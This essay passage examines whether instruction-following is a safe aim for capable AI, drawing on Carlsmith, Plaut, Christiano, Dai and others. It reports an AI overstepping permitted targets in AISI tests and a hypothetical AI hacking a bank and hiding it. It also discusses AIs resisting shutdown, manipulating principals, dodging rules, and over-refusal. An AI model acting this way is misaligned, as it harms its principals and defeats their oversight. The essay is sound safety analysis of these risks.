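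Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to a claim about what usually happens. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, because designers cannot supply nearly enough information to make the goal safe. Under their conditions, random behaviour is harmless because serious damage takes skill. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much like stopping at the second row of the website table.

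All of these results concern systems that push one goal as far as they can. Carlsmith argues that a concept needs to withstand only as much pressure as an AI puts on it. An AI that tries to act honestly while doing something else is less likely to end up in strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Most delegated work is more like the first case, so the theorems are better read as warnings against maximising than as predictions about every incomplete instruction.

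### Asking

If an AI cannot infer what the principal wants from the goal or the surroundings, the obvious next step is to ask her. Whether asking is worthwhile depends partly on the stakes. In the numerical example comparing the two threats, the expected loss at one gap was 0.59 when a custom existed and mistakes were visible, and 18.04 when there was no custom and mistakes were mostly hidden. If the time and annoyance of a question count as a loss of 1 to the principal, the servant, who is in the first position, should buy the meat without asking, but an AI in the second position should ask, provided that the principal can give a useful answer.

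The AI also has to realise that it doesn't know what was wanted. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission in AISI's test, but models often fail to notice ambiguity.

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Benjamin Plaut, describes two relevant sets of experiments. Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how AI systems can recognise unfamiliar situations and respond carefully. In one experiment, published in 2026, he and his colleagues used CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of fetching the coin. In their version, the agent could hand control to a mentor, who finished the level. The aim was to score well with as few requests as possible.

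The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help whenever it had no strongly preferred action. In the other, it had a small chance of asking at every step, so the longer it spent on a level, the more likely it was to ask. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar images did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut suggests that those methods are designed to detect larger changes than a small coin in a new place. He also warns that asking after a long delay works only because running to the wall is harmless, and that if it had killed the character, the agent would have asked too late.

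The other experiments, from 2025, tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that chat models assigned to their answers were poor estimates of how often they were right, so a model might be 90 percent sure but right much less often. Answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be right, especially for more capable models, so a developer could set a threshold below which a model asks for help. However, these questions all had correct answers. A model could be very sure, and correct, that a lab will run faster without leftover blood samples, but never consider whether the manager wants to keep them.

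Even an AI that knows it should ask may find it difficult. Carlsmith describes three obstacles, using manipulation as his main example. He thinks people care deeply about not being manipulated but don't understand very well what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing obviously does, but an emotional appeal may or may not. An AI that can predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser would constantly have to judge whether it was manipulating them, in situations nobody has faced before.

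1. **People may not be able to understand the case.** Carlsmith imagines an AI wondering whether some extremely complex interaction involving a million bots counts as manipulation. It cannot explain the interaction well enough for anyone to judge.
2. **There may be no time.** People could understand the case and give a sensible answer, but the decision has to come first.
3. **The way the AI puts the question may decide the answer.** If it describes the case one way, the person will say yes, and if it describes it another way, she will say no. The AI knows this before it asks.

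The shortage of time is the easiest problem to deal with. A principal can say in advance what the AI should do if it can't reach her, as parents do when they leave their children with a babysitter. The AI then knows what she wants in the meantime, though not what she would have wanted in the case itself.

People who can't follow how something works can often still judge what it would do to them. A nurse who couldn't assess an 80-page laboratory plan could still say whether she minds drawing blood twice. The AI can therefore ask people about the effects, but choosing which effects to mention depends on the same sense of what people care about that it was missing.

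The third obstacle is the most serious, because a better explanation or more time may not remove it. The AI could ask the laboratory manager "Would you like results half an hour sooner?" or "Would you accept a second needle for one patient in fifty?" She might say yes to the first and no to the second. In this case the AI can ask fairly by mentioning both effects, and she has enough laboratory experience to weigh them.

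Where people have no such experience, even a complete description has to put something first and compare the case with something familiar. The granddaughter may answer differently depending on whether the AI describes her grandfather's messages as letters or as a performance. The AI could ask her both ways and tell her if her answers conflict. She would then at least know that she hasn't decided, and the AI's wording wouldn't decide for her.

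Carlsmith does not think these obstacles apply everywhere. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that people don't want it to lie about its motives or copy itself out of their control. He also expects that an AI unsure about a philosophical question can often just ask.

### Holding back

Plaut wants to build asking for help into the way an AI learns, so that it notices when a situation is unfamiliar and asks, or does something known to be safe until help arrives. He argues that developers cannot avoid unfamiliar situations, because no training can cover everything and the world keeps changing. They also cannot train an AI to always respond correctly, because its training may not show which of several goals people meant. Constant supervision would help, but it takes too many people and they may react too slowly.

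An example he calls "Heaven or Hell" shows why an AI cannot just learn from experience here. The AI has two actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and it can't tell beforehand which is which. If it tries them to find out, it may be unable to go back. The mathematical guarantees of many learning methods don't apply in this case because they assume that an agent can recover from any mistake.

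Plaut and his colleagues proved that an AI can do well in such worlds if it has a mentor who demonstrates the right action when asked. The AI asks when its situation is too different from those it has seen. The total number of questions it asks and the total reward it loses compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than time, so their rates fall towards zero. For example, an AI whose questions grew with the square root of time would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so its rate would fall from 1 percent of steps to 0.1 percent.

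The main assumption is that what the AI has learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably the more they differ. The AI also has to measure these differences perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. This may be the hardest requirement to meet in a novel domain. For example, people disagree about whether messages in a dead man's voice are closer to letters or to theatre, so the AI would need much of the human sense of similarity just to know when to ask.

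The guarantee's value also depends on how good the mentor is. An AI that performs nearly as well as its mentor will share any bad habit the mentor has, and the proof does not help when the mentor cannot tell which action is right.

A second theorem does without a mentor. The AI has learned a task that it does well in familiar conditions. At each step it either carries on with the task or abstains, which always earns 0. Carrying on in an unfamiliar situation can go very badly, but the reward may not fall too suddenly as conditions change:

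| reward in x − reward in y | ≤ L × distance between x and y

where L is a fixed limit. Suppose the task earns 1 in the most familiar situation and L is 0.5. At a distance of 2 the AI can be sure of earning at least 0, and at a distance of 4 it cannot lose more than 1. It can therefore explore outwards from what it knows, and abstain when it is too far away to risk a mistake. Over time, it loses less and less per step compared with the best possible policy.

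This works only if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and small changes in a situation never sharply change what is acceptable. Human norms don't seem to meet the second condition, because adding one sentence to a conversation can turn it into blackmail.

A simpler version of holding back already works with language models. Plaut and his colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as e-mail or web browsing, and another model scored the results from 0 to 3. When the prompt only mentioned that the models could quit, their average safety score rose by 0.17. When it told them to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information to act carefully, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Among the proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64.

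That is a very good trade-off, but Plaut notes that the instructions might have worked just by making the models think about safety, whether or not they could quit. Most of the tasks were also ones where people know what harm looks like. An AI in a truly new domain could rarely rule out harm, so it would almost always quit if it followed the instruction strictly.

### Steps that people can undo

An AI that must act without knowing what its principal wants can at least prefer steps she can undo. Plaut distinguishes irreversible errors from irreparable ones. Breaking a window is irreversible, but a glazier can repair the damage. An error is forgivable if somebody can repair the harm at a tolerable cost.

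Repair helps only if somebody notices the mistake. In the example with the numerical losses, suppose the AI guesses wrongly 40 percent of the time and an uncorrected mistake causes a loss of 50. Repairing a mistake causes a loss of 1 if the step is easy to undo and 50 if it isn't.

| | Expected loss if the step is hard to undo | Expected loss if it is easy to undo | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice 90 percent of mistakes in time | 20.00 | 2.36 | 17.64 |
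| People notice 10 percent of mistakes in time | 20.00 | 18.04 | 1.96 |

Making a step easy to undo removes nearly nine tenths of the loss when people notice mistakes, but only about a tenth when they don't. In a novel domain with visible results, reversible steps can therefore restore much of the tolerance for mistakes that was lost without a norm. The AI can try something and undo it if the principal dislikes the result. In a superhuman task, where mistakes may go unnoticed, the same precaution may make people feel safer without reducing the loss much.

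A change must also stay reversible long enough for someone to notice the harm. If the laboratory can return to its old process within the first month, a nurse who notices in the first week that the leftover blood is gone can report it in time. Keeping the old treatment plant ready for a year doesn't help a water company if the new treatment takes eight years to corrode the pipes. Some steps that look reversible become irreversible once other people act on them, such as publishing the plans for a fusion generator.

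An AI can choose steps that make errors easier to notice as well as easier to undo. If the laboratory introduces the new process in only half the wards, patients in one group will need a second needle more often than patients in the other. Somebody may notice the difference even if they hadn't thought of leftovers beforehand. This wouldn't help with the pipes unless the engineers knew to run some of them under harsher conditions.

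People can also stop wanting to go back. Once a family is used to its simulated grandfather, switching him off may feel like losing him again, even though the program is still just as easy to delete.

### What caution costs

The detour around the lava looks wise because the reader knows lava is dangerous. Suppose the unknown square is worth either −6 or +20. The direct route is now worth 4 on average and the detour −7, but the cautious planner still takes the detour because the worst case hasn't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot like theirs would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as a pit of lava. Plaut's agent without a mentor has the same drawback, because it stays away from very unfamiliar situations even if some would have gone well.

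Developers have to take such losses seriously because people use AI to get things done. Anthropic's constitution treats unhelpfulness as a real loss, though sometimes an acceptable one. If the AI abandons the laboratory's new process because it cannot rule out an objection, every patient waits half an hour longer for results. Asking too many questions interrupts people and can also make them less careful. A manager who has approved fifty harmless changes may approve the fifty-first without reading it.

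Businesses are also constantly tempted to make an overcautious AI bolder, because the principal can see that it is slow but may never find out which disasters it avoided. Plaut thinks nobody should deploy an AI in high-stakes work if people cannot at least partly supervise it, but he expects commercial pressure to deploy such AIs anyway. That is why he also studies what an AI can do on its own.

All of this assumes that the AI has a safe fallback. Plaut's second theorem assumes that abstaining earns exactly 0. Marklund and colleagues similarly say that if an electricity company's new coding agent does nothing, the company keeps the value of its present system. That is reasonable on the agent's first day, but doing nothing could black out a city five years later if the company has let its engineers go and the agent makes hundreds of adjustments an hour.

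Even simple robots have trouble with this. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a robot meant to avoid any change immediately broke a moving toy train, because a broken train stayed in the same place. When the train needed a battery, leaving everything alone meant letting it stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their cautious planner needed a baseline for judging which outcomes were bad. When they used the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tended to stay put. Using its usual behaviour in training worked better in their tests, but they expected the right baseline to depend on the situation.

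In familiar work, custom usually settles what doing nothing means. A servant who isn't sure which meat to buy can come home without any, and the household will eat something else. In a novel domain, people may not have agreed on what doing nothing means either. Suppose the granddaughter writes to her simulated grandfather about her divorce, and the AI doesn't reply because it isn't sure what he would have wanted. She knows he once called divorce a disgrace, so she may well take the silence as disapproval.

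The family could decide before they start that whenever the AI is unsure, it should drop the grandfather's voice and say that it is a program and that he left nothing on the subject. She may find that cold, but she will know she is talking to a program, and she can ask the family to change it.

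## Whether the loss of forgiveness defeats instruction-following as an aim

The family's standing order to drop the grandfather's voice protects the granddaughter only if the AI realises it is unsure. An AI that guesses wrongly with full confidence will carry on, and nobody will correct a mistake they can't recognise. Some researchers think this makes instruction-following a poor aim for very capable AI. Others think the aim still holds as long as the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct or stop it.

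The main alternative is value learning, in which an AI learns and acts on what people value. It would not avoid the problem, because an AI can misjudge people's values as easily as their instructions. The dispute is mostly about how much background an AI has to share with people before its honest mistakes become tolerable.

### An argument in four parts

Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* led to a long discussion in 2018 with Paul Christiano and others. One commenter, who uses the name zhukeepa, summed up his position in four claims:

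1. To generalise as a person does, an AI has to learn human representations, meaning roughly the concepts people use to divide up the world.
2. On sufficiently general and open-ended tasks, an AI has to generalise as a person does to be safe. Otherwise, a mistake made in good faith will probably lead to catastrophe.
3. On a wide range of narrow tasks, it does not have to. His examples are the board game Go, proving theorems and probably much of engineering.
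4. Open-ended tasks are safe to the extent that people can split them into narrow ones.

If all four claims are true, an instruction-following AI without human concepts is safe on narrow tasks but dangerous on any open-ended task that is hard to split into smaller ones.

To support the first claim, zhukeepa described an awkward friend who brought slips of paper on dates and read clever replies from them when he was stuck. Telling him to stop is easy, but it only teaches him a rule about paper. It is much harder to explain the problem so that he also avoids similar mistakes, such as setting a timer for each topic, because he lacks a sense of what a date is like for the other person.

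This claim is plausible, but it is less damaging now than it was in 2018. Dai pointed out that early versions of an AI built by iterated amplification would lack ordinary language, human values and common sense. Today's models, however, start from human writing, and Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they therefore have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from an early stage, though he adds that an AI can have a concept without being motivated by it.

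The third claim looks safe for Go, where the rules settle everything that matters about a move. It is more doubtful for engineering, since the hospital laboratory's new process and the fusion generator were both engineering tasks. A task is narrow in the relevant sense only if its specification covers everything people care about in the result, and an engineer can easily think it does when it doesn't. The fourth claim is true, but the laboratory could have passed thirty narrow checks and still lost the leftover blood.

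Most of the disagreement concerns the second claim. To explain it, zhukeepa calls an AI "high-impact calibrated" if, whenever its principal would consider an action high-impact, the AI recognises this with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. He thinks corrigibility depends on this, because an AI can check important actions with its principal only if it knows which ones are important.

Suppose an AI faces 500 high-impact decisions a year and ε is 0.01, so it fails to recognise five of them as high-impact and goes ahead without asking. If one in ten of these unchecked decisions ends in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 41 percent. If one in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk depends on how often an honest mistake is catastrophic. People can also misjudge what is high-impact,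 as zhukeepa acknowledged, so even a perfectly calibrated AI would miss whatever its principal overlooks.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that AI systems will probably generalise differently from people. He concluded that safety should not rest on detailed claims about how an AI will behave in conditions unlike its training. He separated good performance, which developers need only in the conditions they train for, from control, which they need everywhere. Making an AI generalise like a person is one way to keep control of it, but he did not think it was the only way or an especially promising one.

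He hoped developers could at least prevent errors of commission in new conditions, meaning active steps against the principal, such as deceiving her or disabling the off switch. An AI that fails to think of the leftover blood has made an error of omission. An AI would have to know everything that matters to avoid every such error, but it can avoid active deception just by not doing something it would have to plan.

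In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano explains why he expects this to be fairly easy. An AI doesn't need an accurate model of a person to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. It is also easier to tell whether a plan would mislead someone than to invent one that does, so an AI clever enough to invent such a plan should be able to predict that she would object. He expects these predictions to improve as AI becomes more capable, but mostly in conditions like those in training.

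His other main reply was that subtle, catastrophic mistakes made in good faith are rare. Most of the ones he could think of were like accidentally starting a nuclear war, and making an AI generalise like a person would not obviously prevent that, since people could do it too. He asked zhukeepa for any examples he had missed.

Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano listed some decisions that a well-meaning AI might get wrong. It might give in to someone who threatens to blow up the world, accept too high a risk of human extinction while defending its principal's values, or run simulations that turn out to contain suffering minds. He meant these as examples of problems that people will face whether or not they build AI. zhukeepa replied that these were exactly the mistakes he was afraid of, and that a safe AI would consult people before making any of them.

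Christiano answered that an AI can usually tell that such a decision is important without knowing the right answer. An AI may need great sophistication to judge whether a permanent agreement is good, but very little to notice that it is permanent and commits a lot of resources. He thought zhukeepa was imagining an AI that was brilliant in some ways and implausibly stupid in others. Dai replied that iterated amplification could well produce such an AI, because it might work much better in some fields than in others.

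The reply about permanence is strong for decisions that look momentous from the start, but weaker for those that look routine. Throwing away a tube of blood is irreversible, but laboratories do it all day, and an AI that asked before every irreversible act would be asking constantly. A decision's permanence may also not be obvious, as with the water treatment that corroded the town's pipes.

Christiano accepted that an AI's good intentions are not enough to avoid catastrophe, and that people also have to make assumptions about what the AI can notice and understand. One such assumption is that if an AI can devise a plan that scores well because it kills someone, it can also notice that the plan kills someone and understand that this is bad, or at least worth asking about. He thought researchers could test some of these assumptions, but that others would sometimes be false. A plan may look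 good because of an unfortunate fact about the world that nobody, including the AI, understands.

He set such cases aside because no clever design seemed likely to avoid them without making the AI uncompetitive, because a well-motivated human assistant would make the same mistakes, and because there was little sign that these mistakes were worse than others an AI might make. The comparison with a human assistant is fair to the AI, but it leaves out much of why people tolerate a human assistant's mistakes. The human assistant usually does work that his employer can judge, and does it slowly enough for her to object.

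### The AI that robbed a bank

In Dai's own example, he asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into his bank undetectably because it doesn't know that this is against his morals. Dai asked what kind of failure this was.

Christiano called it a failure of competence. In his view the AI would be incorrigible only if it had acted to avoid being corrected:

| Version of the hack | Christiano's classification |
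|---|---|
| The AI doesn't realise that its user would object | Failure of competence |
| The AI hides the hack because it expects its user to correct it otherwise | Incorrigible |
| The AI cuts back the reports or questions through which its user normally corrects it | Incorrigible |

Another commenter, William, classified the original example differently. He thought the AI had made a rough model of its user's morals and then optimized for it too hard, which is a fault in how it pursues goals. In his view, the AI could have avoided the hack without knowing more about theft, because knowing that hard optimization of a rough model tends to end badly would have been enough for it to ask the user first. If the user had approved of the hack but the AI had underestimated the police and landed him in jail, William would instead have blamed its competence.

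The user may be unable to tell the versions apart, because in each he sees only that he has more money. He can recover from the mistake if he finds out about it, and the AI's motive matters only if it affects whether he does.

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that a corrigible AI can recover from small errors. He compares it to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drifts back to the path after a small misstep, whereas someone on a balance beam would fall. An AI with only a rough idea of its user's wishes still knows that the user would like it to understand them better. It will therefore keep the user informed, accept corrections and build successors that do the same. If a corrigible AI robbed a bank, it would have no reason to hide this from its user, who could return the money after learning of the robbery and explain to the AI why it shouldn't steal.

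But the AI must also think the hack worth mentioning. If it sees nothing wrong with what it did, it may report only that it earned £40,000 online. The instructions also leave open what to report, and the AI decides this with the same poor sense of what its user cares about. A complete log would help, since almost anyone would notice a break-in at a bank. It would help much less if it ran to two million lines, or if only an expert could recognise the questionable act.

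Christiano partly allowed for this. His plan was to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, work out whether doing so really creates a ravine, and make the AI competent enough to stay in it. He said Dai's concerns mainly affected the last step. He also thought an AI could probably learn not to hack banks, and that one such theft would not be nearly serious enough to leave people unable to recover.

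He was probably right that ignorance would not be the problem, since any current model can explain why robbing a bank is wrong. However, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated systems outside a written list of permitted targets. A modern version of the bank robbery would more likely come from an AI that knew the limit and crossed it anyway. If so, Christiano's defence of honest mistakes would not apply.

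The objection is harder to dismiss when the mistakes are smaller. Suppose the AI opens forty accounts in its user's name to collect the sign-up bonuses. This may be legal, and some people would be delighted, but others would be mortified. Christiano claimed only that catastrophic mistakes are rare, so mistakes of this size could be common without contradicting him, but an AI that made thousands of them unnoticed would still be a bad delegate.

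### Doing what people mean, and checking

In 2024 the researcher Seth Herd argued that instruction-following is an easier aim than giving an AI human values, and that developers are more likely to choose it. In his version, which he calls "do what I mean and check", the AI works out what its principal means by an instruction and checks with her before doing anything with large effects. Nobody has to write down human values precisely, and if the AI has misunderstood, the principal can give it a new instruction.

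An obvious objection is that this still requires value learning. To know what she means by "make some money", the AI has to know that she objects to theft, would rather not be embarrassed, and has many other preferences she has never stated. If it understands all that, it might as well act on her values directly.

Dai put a similar question to Christiano, who answered that an AI can use its best guess about a person's values, V, in two ways. It can ask, "What behavior is best according to values {V}?", or it can ask what it should do given that V is only its best guess. An AI that asks the first question has no reason to learn more about the person, and her attempts to correct it get in the way of V. An AI that asks the second has a reason to learn more, and it should also notice that something has gone wrong if its plan includes a step to prevent her from stopping it.

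He applied this to small tasks as well. An AI making toast should work out the advantages and drawbacks of each method while devising it, rather than find the fastest method and then consider whether it is acceptable. That way, every part of its planning takes her wishes into account.

This answers the objection in principle. Instruction-following needs a model of what people value, but the AI uses the model to interpret a request, and the person still makes the final decision. *Corrigibility* also gives a reason to prefer this arrangement. If an AI accepts correction only because it happens to share its principal's long-term goals, a slight difference between their goals can make them opponents. If it accepts correction because its principal wants it to, it can be somewhat wrong about her goals and still let her correct it.

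Herd's check protects the person giving instructions only when the AI knows that an action has large effects and can describe them, and she can judge the description. On a superhuman task she may be unable to judge it, and in a novel domain she may have no settled view to give. She still makes the final decision in both cases, but it may be poorly informed.

### Motives that are not quite human

Carlsmith defends instruction-following against a more pessimistic argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that today's methods will produce AI with a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something people would find worthless.

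Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, and he accepts that even slightly wrong values would produce a roughly worthless world if a superintelligence pursued them as hard as it could. But he wants developers to build an AI that follows instructions, not one that reshapes the future according to its own values. He also wants it to refuse to "go rogue" by, for example, resisting shutdown, copying itself out of people's control or seizing power. He thinks an AI can do all this with motives that only roughly match human ones.

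He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI could still be honest in every case that matters. Two people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about whether some bizarre act would be dishonest, but someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to lie in it.

He also compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar kind of photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat is usually good enough for recognising one, but searching for the most cat-like image leads to the cases where the concept is odd. Refusing to go rogue is more like recognising a cat, because the AI only has to recognise certain options and reject them.

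Carlsmith adds that nobody has made a good case that a small error in an AI's reasons for accepting correction would usually lead it to seize power. This is a fair challenge to the pessimists, but the lack of a good case isn't evidence that such errors are safe. The cat comparison is also favourable in one respect, because anyone can check the answer by looking at the photograph.

Carlsmith names two problems he thinks are serious even for an AI with human concepts. Suppose somebody tells an AI to make as much money as it can over ten years without lying or breaking the law.

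- **It may find a way around the limit.** If it won't lie, it may mislead investors with true statements. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour, meaning the closest harmful option that the rule doesn't cover.
- **The limit may have the wrong weight.** If it has too little, the AI will lie once the profit is large enough. If it has too much, the AI may become so afraid of saying anything false that it is useless.

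In a critical reply to the essay, a commenter argues that training will make both problems worse. People often keep to norms because they like to think of themselves as decent, so the norm is part of what they want. But developers mainly reward an AI for results. The commenter therefore expects the AI's strongest planning to aim at results and to work against norms that were added on top. Such an AI might even treat a possible order to stop from its operator as one more obstacle to finishing the task.

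Carlsmith concedes much of this. He puts more weight on how current systems behave fairly well in situations their training did not cover, and says people could get a great deal of useful work from future systems that follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots. He wrote this before AISI published its tests of Astra, which make that standard look less reassuring for agents with powerful tools.

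### Manipulation and the order of work

The argument that rough motives are good enough depends on the worst acts being easy to recognise. Carlsmith considers manipulation the exception, and thinks AI systems systematically manipulating people would be a catastrophe on the same scale as losing control of the world.

This exception is a particular problem for instruction-following, because correction depends on the principal's judgement. Suppose an AI could persuade almost anyone to accept its plan in an hour's conversation. It would never need to disable its off switch, because the principal would never want to press it. She would keep every formal power over the AI, but her approval would no longer be evidence that it had guessed her wishes correctly. The AI may not intend this, and may sincerely believe that it is explaining its plan well.

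Carlsmith also worries about policy decisions that people can't easily follow, such as how to govern the world after superhuman AI arrives or how to settle space. A wrong decision there might become permanent before anyone recognised the mistake.

He does not conclude that people must solve such questions before they build advanced AI. Instead, he proposes to make instruction-following safe in four steps:

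1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue, using accurate evaluations.
2. Make sure that it isn't just pretending in order to pass.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until people can justifiably predict what it will do when going rogue is a real option.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue in those situations.

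He would apply this to moderately capable systems first, then use them for safety research, including research on how to build AI whose motives people understand. He stresses that relying on superintelligent AI with strange motives would be extremely dangerous, and he hopes these earlier systems will help people avoid doing so.

The fourth step most resembles filling a gap, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it because people can list many of the worst acts in advance. The loss of forgiveness harms the first step more. If people cannot judge the AI's work, their evaluations won't be accurate, and they may approve systems that fill gaps badly. Carlsmith hopes other AI systems will help with the judging, but the known methods still depend on somebody recognising what the principal would mind.

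### When skill makes up for imperfect values

People often delegate to someone whose values differ from theirs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a financial adviser who charges fees that his clients would rather not pay. Many clients still do better with him than alone. Herrmann and colleagues ask when this reasoning justifies delegating to an AI. They consider how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and which decisions and options it has access to, which they call its "reach".

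They prove that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if the AI shares every preference between acts that she would have after learning exactly what it believes and wants. Handing over a single kind of decision requires much less, as one of their examples shows. A woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain. Somebody will offer her a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. The AI's forecast will be either 60 or 40 percent. She believes that the AI is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if the forecast is 60 percent and impossible if it is 40 percent.

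These are the average profits at three possible prices:

| Price of the bet | She decides alone | The AI decides | She sees the forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.35 |
| $0.50 | $0.00 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.05 |

The AI never does worse than she would alone, so she should let it decide, whatever the price turns out to be. They would still disagree in some cases. If the price were $0.90 and she saw a forecast of 60 percent, she would buy the bet and the AI would not. This disagreement is about facts, but Herrmann and colleagues argue that skill can make up for a difference in values in the same way.

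An AI's greater reach can count for or against delegating to it. It may find better opportunities than its principal could, but it may also have options that she lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, or get into situations that she would never face. Suppose an AI saves a laboratory £10 on each of 1,000 purchases, but the manager would have rejected fifty of its choices, and each of those costs the laboratory £100. The laboratory is still £5,000 better off. If the AI may also sign supply contracts, it might save another £1,000 but have a one in ten chance of committing the laboratory to a contract that costs £80,000. The laboratory would then lose £2,000 overall on average, even though the AI's values and skill are the same, because its mistakes have become more expensive.

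This is a good reason not to reject instruction-following just because an AI's guesses are imperfect. But the manager has to estimate how often the AI guesses wrong and what its mistakes cost. If she notices only five of the fifty bad purchases, she will think the AI saved her £9,500, and may let it sign contracts because of that record. Hidden mistakes therefore harm her directly and also distort her decision about how much to delegate next. Herrmann and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the AI's values and skill, but they assume that the principal is an ideal reasoner, and even ideal reasoning can't correct for evidence she never sees.

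### What evidence could settle

Some of this dispute is empirical. Christiano and zhukeepa disagreed about how often a well-meaning AI would make a disastrous mistake that nobody noticed. Researchers could study less serious cases by letting AI systems do ordinary work, then paying people from different occupations to look for unwanted choices with hindsight and plenty of time. They could also test whether an AI recognises which of its decisions people would consider important. Both studies would miss mistakes that even a thorough audit cannot find, so a low count would be only partly reassuring. Researchers can also test whether a trained limit holds when breaking it would help the AI succeed, and tests like AISI's already provide some evidence.

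Other disagreements are about what it means for an AI to try to serve someone. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant can be described both as trying to do what his employer wants and as trying to buy apples, which his employer doesn't want. Christiano uses the first description, so for him an AI can be aligned even if it makes a terrible moral error in good faith. He accepts that such an AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake.

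Dai found this use of the word unintuitive, and asked how bad an AI's misunderstanding could get before it no longer made sense to say the AI was trying to do what he wanted. Christiano had no formal definition. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "alignment" more broadly. For him, an aligned AI has to achieve something ambitious without accidentally causing anything its operators would consider terrible, including in ways they failed to foresee.

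No experiment can show which definition of "alignment" is right, but the choice affects what people think a developer has promised. Dai warned that readers who know the broader meaning will assume that a method for "alignment" also prevents disastrous misunderstandings. Christiano, who used a narrower definition, acknowledged that dangerous misunderstandings might become more common even if his approach worked. He was aiming for an AI that could at least discuss that risk sensibly with people.
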